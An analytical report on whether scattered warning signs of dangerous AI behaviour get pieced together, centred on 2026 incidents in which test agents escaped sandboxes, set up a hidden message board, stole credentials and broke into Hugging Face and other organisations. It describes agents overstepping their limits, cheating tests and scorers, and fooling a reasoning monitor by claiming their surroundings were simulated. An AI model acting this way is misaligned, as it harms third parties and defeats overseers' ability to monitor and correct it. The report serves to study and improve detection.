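# Would scattered early warning signs of dangerous AI behaviour be pieced together in time?

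## What counts as a warning sign, and the five steps from sign to decision

Early warning means trying to recognise a danger from partial evidence in time to prevent harm. Intelligence services do this for surprise attacks, and airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants do it for accidents. Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem. An AI system that behaves dangerously may leave evidence with the company that trained it, a business that uses it, the owner of a computer it has broken into and a government office, but each may hold too little to recognise the danger alone. Would anyone combine the evidence before serious harm occurred?

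One reason to ask this of AI in particular is that one company trains a model, another rents out the computers it runs on, and thousands more build it into their products. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every potential indicator of harm. The other reason is recent experience. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers then quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms.

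### Signals, noise and incidents

A signal is evidence that actually points to the danger. Noise is evidence that looks relevant but has another cause, and so hides the signals. Roberta Wohlstetter brought the two terms into the study of warning with her history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. She found that American analysts had the relevant material but could not pick it out from the rest. The introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter, 2009) recounts her argument and adds that the commission on the September 11 attacks cited her book prominently.

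According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's agents began posting lists of links in May 2026 on a dormant German wiki for programmers, and a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The posts were a signal that AI agents were using a stranger's website for their own purposes, but the moderator reasonably took them for noise, since lists of links on a dormant wiki usually are spam.

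An account that works day and night at a speed no human could sustain is an example of noise. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave, and it gives this one a low value because it is easily mimicked. An ordinary backup script would leave the same trace.

Many of the cases involve agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The sandbox in OpenAI's July test was supposed to have no internet access. A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did during one run. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*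 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) mentions a model that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported for cheating. Asked to update a web app, the model instead made a fake version and took a screenshot of it. The screenshot alone might pass inspection, but a full transcript would show the model making the fake.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator allowed. Bollinger and colleagues describe one from December 2025, when a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, received a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government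 form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The event was a near miss because the department processed none of them, but it was also an incident because nobody had allowed the model to use the real site.

Published definitions differ on whether an AI incident must involve harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents. This difference matters because near misses make up most of the available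 evidence in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. The ratio for AI may be quite different, but if it is similar, a collection limited to actual harm will omit most of the early signs.

### Who can hold a sign

| Holder | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
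|---|---|---|
| Developer (a company that trains AI models) | Transcripts, test results, unreleased models | What an agent did on other people's machines; how customers have set up the model |
| Deployer (an organisation that uses someone else's model) | The agent's actions in its own systems | The model's test history; the same fault at other deployers |
| Victim | Traces on its own systems | Whose model it was and what task it had |
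| Outside tester or researcher | The models it has access to; activity on public websites | Most internal use; the operator behind public activity |
| Government agency | Reports that reach it; its own systems | Whatever nobody reports |
| User | One conversation or task | Whether others have met the same behaviour |

The developer usually has the most evidence and may be the only one with any. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, so the gap between what companies and governments know could grow. A developer can also withhold a warning sign. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about the wiki posts.

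Outsiders more often lack attribution, which means establishing which system caused an event and whose system it was. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki posts in late August while looking for unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. They had enough evidence to connect the posts with OpenAI, but outsiders don't always have that much. *Incident Investigations*, a public list of agent activity on the internet kept by the research lab Transluce, has an October 2026 entry on a possible agent searching five archives of old newspapers, marked "Model and operator unknown".

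A government agency may have a sign on its own servers and not recognise it. An incomplete visa form gives a clerk little reason to suspect an AI model, and the government learned what had happened from Anthropic. Users are numerous, but each sees very little, and they tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products: 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If AI users do likewise, most complaints will go to deployers, and the developer, which could compare them with its transcripts, will hear of only some.

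Cloud companies can also observe an agent's network traffic and its use of computing power. But Bollinger and colleagues point out that they are not the organisations now watching for AI safety risks, so a cloud company may have a warning sign in its data that nobody there has the job of finding.

### The five steps

To prevent harm, a sign has to pass through five steps.

1. Noticing: a person or a monitoring program picks out the evidence and records it.
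2. Sharing: whoever has the record passes it to someone who may hold other pieces.
3. Finding the pattern: someone sets several records side by side and sees that they have a common cause.
4. Judging: someone with authority decides how likely and how serious the danger is.
5. Acting: someone does something that reduces the harm, such as stopping a run, cancelling stolen passwords or warning the next victim.

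The wiki posts could have served as a warning to the outside world only if the moderator had doubted that they were spam and told somebody beyond the site. That person would have needed to know of other odd behaviour by agents. Someone at OpenAI or in government would then have had to take this seriously and get the agents stopped.

Policy debates often concentrate on the second step. Slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, a company's formal notice to an authority, and the containment of an incident. They warn against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar point about the middle of the sequence: collecting information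 on incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

A simple model shows how much the weakest step matters. Let p₁ be the chance that someone notices the sign, p₂ the chance that a noticed sign reaches someone else, and so on to p₅, the chance that a correct judgement leads to effective action. The chance of success is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With 0.8 at every step, a figure many organisations would be happy with, P is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Two signs in three come to nothing. If one step falls to 0.2 while the other four stay at 0.8, P drops to about 0.08, whichever step it is. Perfecting the four good steps would then raise P only to 0.2, since the product can never exceed its smallest factor, while repairing the weak one would bring back the 0.33. (The figures are illustrative and do not estimate how any real organisation performs.)

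This arithmetic assumes that a single sign is enough to reveal the danger. The probability is lower when signs must be combined. If the danger becomes visible only when someone compares a developer's record with a victim's, both organisations must notice and both must share. The first two steps then each count twice, and P falls to 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. With three organisations it is about 0.13. Having several signs helps only if any one of them would be enough. With two such signs travelling by separate routes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.55.

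The model is seriously limited because the steps are not independent. Multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Using rates measured separately for each step can make the result too low or too high. Glaring signs, for example, are easier both to notice and to believe. If half of all signs are glaring and pass every step, while the other half are faint and pass each step with a chance of 0.6, the average per step is still 0.8, but the overall chance is about 0.54. Dependence can also lower the overall chance. A more sensitive monitor produces more alerts, which staff must sort through. If noticing improves from 0.8 to 0.95 but judging slips from 0.8 to 0.6 under the load, the overall chance falls to 0.29.

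*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), a study of why intelligence failures recur, gives reason to doubt that the steps happen in sequence, because it argues that analysis and decision interact. A manager known to dismiss a certain kind of warning will probably receive fewer of them, so a weakness in judging warnings looks like a weakness in sharing them. The product is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for forecasting whether a given warning will succeed.

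### What "in time" means

A sign can pass all five steps and still arrive too late. If d₁ to d₅ are the delays at the steps and T is the interval between the first usable sign and the harm, a warning comes in time only when

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ < T

"Usable" means that someone could have recognised the sign with the knowledge available at the time. Without this condition, anyone looking back could measure the delay from almost any odd event. The wiki posts began on 24 May and the outside researchers found them in late August, so noticing alone took about three months by that route. If the posts had foreshadowed some harm in July, the later steps would have come too late, however fast they were.

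Some delay is deliberate. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical treatment of warning before an attack, considers an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. Waiting makes a correct judgement more likely but uses up part of T, whose length nobody knows in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that individuals cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and that by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

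### Three kinds of failure

Harm can occur without an effective warning because no sign existed, because nobody pieced the signs together, or because somebody did but was not believed or did not act. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

Better reporting cannot help when no sign existed. The remedy is to create evidence, through fuller logs or more testing, or to build safeguards that do not depend on warning. This kind of failure may become more common. Bollinger and colleagues observe that outsiders can see fewer traces as agents move from cloud services to machines that their owners run themselves.

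When signs existed but nobody connected them, the remedies are channels between organisations, common formats for reports and a body whose job is to compare the reports. Such a body is easy to neglect, because in an industry where so many parties hold evidence, each can assume that another is comparing it. Schelling includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" in his list of the sources of surprise.

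If someone pieced the signs together but nobody acted, more reports will not help and could do harm by adding to the noise. The outcome then depends on who has the authority to stop a system and what evidence obliges them to use it. Betts thought major intelligence failures most often followed this pattern, with leaders hearing correct estimates and dismissing them. He blamed the failures mainly on leaders' psychology, and much less on analysts who overlook data. He also doubted that reorganisation could cure the problem, since the usual remedies create new difficulties while solving old ones.

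An investigator can tell the three apart by asking whether any record of the danger predates the harm, whether any one person or team had seen enough of the records to recognise it, and what they then did. The answers may differ between organisations in the same case. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the wiki agents down on 22 June, when most of their activity stopped. If he is right, somebody at the company had noticed and acted while outsiders still knew nothing. A duty to report might have informed outsiders sooner, but it would not have helped the moderator, who had seen the posts three weeks earlier and had no reason to think they were anything but spam.

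## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and who knew what when

In late May 2026, within days of the first posts on the German wiki, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents they were. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

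Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The agents behind the intrusion were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a weakness in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on public sale. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on them were the most likely to look for another way to get a passing score.

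### Inside OpenAI, from May to 7 July

On 12 May an agent in a training run was missing a file it needed. It left a note on an internal service from which agents install software packages, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May some of the agents had also reached the internet.

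Around that date, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whom the team told.

Hugging Face may have had traces of its own by then. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in a different research project used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created content on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI has found no evidence that its agents' activity on 26 May was connected with the July intrusion.

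The next sign came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged a port sweep, a check of which machines on the network would respond. Staff on call traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, so a second group at OpenAI now knew about the messages. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a test of hacking skill can be expected to set off security alerts, and the staff may have dismissed this one as noise. They apparently did not find out that agents had obtained administrator rights over the package service the day before.

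Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence of a serious compromise. They took the service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker.

This was a prompt response to a security fault, but it did not deal with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board. The rebuild also wiped the messages from the live service, though OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage. The software maker heard about the flaw within a day, but the people deciding whether to run more agents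 apparently did not learn what the agents had been doing with the service. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws, whereas OpenAI concedes that novel agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board.

### At Hugging Face, from 9 to 16 July

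On 9 July agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. The next day one of them found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data to an agent for the first time, and by Sunday the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines.

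Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own account. But nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority, and they were not pieced together while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a more favourable impression, crediting the discovery to an AI-based system that correlated signals. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first disclosure of confidential data. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

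The investigators then had to analyse about 17,600 recorded actions. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and noze notes that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

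On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both explanations involved an attacker who had chosen the target, which left out the possibility of a developer's own test.

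The lack of attribution could itself have had consequences. The security specialist Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For several days after the notice, the public could not rule out that such a model was responsible.

### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. By then Hugging Face had the traces of the attack, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that had carried it out. The companies were in contact, but nobody had a reason to compare these records.

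Agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials. OpenAI states that nothing at the time tied this activity to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

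OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server's name. A name in a log is weak evidence by itself, because attackers often work through other people's machines, as these agents had done at Modal. Finding the same stolen credentials in two separate investigations is much stronger evidence. But OpenAI was looking for those credentials only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, so the discovery depended a good deal on luck.

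### Where each sign stopped

| Date | What someone knew, or could have known | Where it stopped | Days before the intrusion | Days before the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and the internet without permission | Sharing: the leaders of the July response are unaware of the board | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace an alert to an evaluation and find the board | Judging: they advise that the run need not stop | 14 | 23 |
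| 5 July | Responders find a serious compromise of the package service | Finding the pattern: they repair the service without grasping what the messages mean | 6 | 15 |
| By 10 July | Transcripts record agents breaking out of their limits again | Noticing: no automatic monitor is reading these transcripts | More than 1 | About 10 |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's tools produce separate alerts | Finding the pattern: the alerts do not come together during the attack | None | 9 |
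| 16–17 July | OpenAI learns of the intrusion from the public notice | Finding the pattern: it asks only about its own data | None | 4 |

The two longest intervals start on 26 May. The first runs 46 days, to the intrusion on 11 July, and the second runs 55 days, to 20 July. Both figures are approximate, because OpenAI dates the first observation only to "around the same time" as the events of 26 May. The first interval would be 44 days if it ended on 9 July, when Hugging Face's record starts and the agents were setting up their base elsewhere.

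The warning time T depends on which sign was the first usable one. It was 46 days if the May observation was clear enough, 14 days if only the June alert was, and 6 days if nobody could have known before the compromise of 5 July. Even 6 days would have been plenty, because people only needed to leave the evaluations switched off.

As far as the published record shows, the May observation never reached the people who made the link, so the 55 days do not measure how long a warning took to travel through OpenAI. Those people started from the new alert on 19 July and had the answer a day later. Acting seems to have been the strongest of the five steps. On both 5 July and 19 July, responders began containing a compromise the same day they recognised it. Faster containment would have helped less than telling the July responders what their colleagues had seen in May and June.

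Even after the intrusion ended, comparing evidence sooner would have been useful. If the companies had done so on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents two days before they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had already posted 1,188 messages, so anyone who had looked at the service on 9 July would have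 seen a lot of activity.

Agents also acknowledged fairly explicitly in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. The most common reasons they gave were that it would help the group's research into cheating and that they wanted to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. OpenAI estimates that its current transcript monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given what the agents wrote, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

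The researchers also found that many of the agents stopped at the same time, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were inactive by early that day. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents about a day and a half later. According to Hugging Face's account, which Schneier reproduces, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. But the attack might have gone further if the agents that stopped early had kept running, so the limited damage is not good evidence that detection worked in time.

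The researchers had unusually good access to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then provided many more after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

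The investigation had several limits:

- OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The events of May were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation.
- The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers saw only one from before the service was wiped.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The researchers state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
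- There was far too much material to read by hand, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and the researchers could not rule out deliberate deception.
- Some activity was missing. The researchers estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

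They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but not of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. For that, the public depends on OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. The company had reasons to play down its own failures, so its admissions are probably reliable but may be incomplete.

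### How the first accounts differ from the later ones

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected that attack. The August report makes clear that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that the link to the attack emerged only in conversation with Hugging Face. Neither the statement nor the updates of 28 and 29 July mentioned any earlier signs.

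Press accounts had the same gap. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. This fits the alert of 19 July but puts the first signs almost eight weeks later than the August report does. Willison's timeline, compiled from OpenAI's 5 August talk, goes back to the first messages in May but omits the internal team's observation and the alert of 27 June. It also dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while the later report gives 17 July.

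The August report shows that people had noticed warning signs twice before the compromise of 5 July. The July accounts suggest instead that OpenAI noticed nothing until it was too late, which would make better monitoring the remedy. If people had already noticed, better monitoring might have produced one more observation that led to no action.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) accordingly describes the attack as an elaborate cover-up. In July, Forlini had written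 that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which the transcripts contradict. This matters for early warning because many of these agents mentioned the violation in their reasoning, which they could not have done if they hadn't recognised it.

### Missed signs or hindsight

One reading is that the signs were there and OpenAI missed them. Staff had twice seen the forbidden behaviour itself, and a third group then found that agents had seized control of an internal service. If agents that should be isolated are talking to each other and using the internet, the isolation has failed. That is a reason to stop them, even if nobody can predict what they might attack.

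OpenAI partly accepts this. In the technical report, it concedes only that, looking back, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post OpenAI published the same day, admits fault by saying that these signals "should have" done so. It also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early warning signs contributed to the incident.

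Alternatively, the signs may look clear only because everyone now knows what happened, an effect called hindsight bias. Investigators picked them out of an enormous amount of material, and OpenAI's review after the incident covered millions of model runs. Models cheat on tests often enough that OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort, so one more agent looking for a shortcut in May would not have stood out. An alert about hacking during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation. OpenAI also calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so there was no precedent to compare it with. The responders did fix the fault they had found in early July, but the agents later got out through a different one.

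The second reading is correct that nobody could reasonably have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from the evidence of May or June. But the first reading is stronger for the decision on 7 July, which required only that someone ask whether the agents would look for another way out once the old one had closed. The message board was good evidence that they would. By then OpenAI had both the board and the compromise on record, and waiting would have meant delaying a test. The first reading is weakest for late May, when a single team had seen a few instances of odd behaviour and nothing had yet broken.

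The on-call advice of 27 June is harder to judge. The staff had found the board and knew that agents were using it to get into other parts of the network, which seems enough to justify stopping a run. But OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts they handled that month or how many proved harmless. If there were hundreds, letting the run continue may have been an ordinary decision that turned out badly, but if there were only a few, it was a serious mistake even without hindsight.

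## How warning signs are noticed and recorded

OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden behaviour twice before the attack on Hugging Face. In several other incidents in 2026, the developers held the transcripts but nobody noticed anything for months, so the process failed at the first of the five steps.

### The routes and what each one misses

Misbehaviour can come to light through automated monitors, staff who read transcripts, outside testers, victims, users and later searches of old records.

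A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks an agent's actions or transcript for particular kinds of behaviour. Automated monitoring is the only method that can cover every run and stop one in progress, but its designers must decide beforehand what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built after its July incidents. The monitor blocks the action and alerts a person when an agent tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It might not detect an agent that misuses its legitimate access.

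People who read transcripts can recognise behaviour that nobody thought to look for. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training as a result. But there are far too many transcripts for people to read, and Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, by automated means and after the fact. Suppose that reviewers check a random fraction f of all runs and never overlook anything. If the misbehaviour occurred in k runs, their chance of catching at least one is

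1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If reviewers check a random sample of, say, 10% of runs, they have a 34% chance of catching something that happened in four runs, and a 10% chance if it happened in one. Sampling is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its monitors about faulty training environments, and those environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

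Outside testers try things that a developer may not have tried. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions in METR's own evaluations that METR judged to be cheating, and says there were probably failed attempts too. But testers mostly see only their own runs, and they can overlook faults in their own test setups. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several large AI developers, did not know until late July that agents could reach the internet from a test environment it had built.

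Victims see only the effects of an agent's actions, and sometimes not even those. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter discarded the tip as spam before it reached detectives. The filter worked as intended, and the moderator of the German wiki had also done their job, but both removed a warning sign.

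Users notice problems that affect them, but a convincing fake, such as the web app screenshot in METR's case, can satisfy them. METR's collection also suggests that few user complaints are made public. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Of these, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes about its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so nearly all the evidence passed through the developers. Anthropic's larger share does not show that its models misbehave more than others, since it also reflects how much the company publishes.

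If records were kept, people can search them later for a pattern that nobody knew about at the time. This is too late to prevent any harm the search uncovers, but it may prevent further harm.

### Anthropic's two searches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day and identified three incidents on the second.

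All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a practice network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had left it open. The incidents took up six runs between them:

- In four runs of one exercise, agents attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. They reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
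- In a single run, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- In another single run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

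The search missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly and had many transcripts to go through. The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These were not among the 141,006 transcripts examined, so reading those more closely would not have revealed the incident. Anthropic found the missing group in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

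In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. The model then broke into a third party's machine, collected login details and read one person's private information. The repeated attempts to quit would have been an obvious warning sign to anyone watching.

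Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed these. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

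This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that there were no more of them. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but a search that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that did damage inside Anthropic's own systems. The result also does not rule out milder incidents, some of which Anthropic disclosed in October.

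The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for three to four months. Anthropic doesn't give separate dates for the remaining two.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. It later notified the third and the victim of the January incident, but it has not reported whether either had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which routinely open new packages to inspect them. PyPI evidently recognised the package as malware, but it learned from Anthropic that the package was connected with an AI test.

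Live monitoring could have made a large difference, because each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The agent that published the package on PyPI reached the internet at around the 30th of its 1,881 recorded actions and published at around the 1,400th. Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on the incidents. The live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but this result is probably optimistic, because the company built them after the incidents and knew what to look for. Another new monitor, which reads an agent's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI case, because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted the claim. Anthropic now considers the agent's reasoning biased.

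### Incidents at other organisations

| Incident | When | Who found it, and how | Time until discovery | Did those affected notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one intrusion | January 2026 | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR | About 7 months | Not reported |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, in a search after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Two had not; not reported for the other |
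| Google: three intrusions | May 2026 | Apparently Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | 2 to 3 months | Unclear |
| Meta: one intrusion | Unclear | Probably Irregular, in the same way | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute: 19 unauthorised actions | 25–28 July 2026 | Its own security monitoring | Up to 3 days | Some did, but not that it was a test |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August 2026 | Anthropic, in reviews of transcripts | Up to 5 months for the first, 2 for the others | Apparently not |

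The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made the quickest discovery. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

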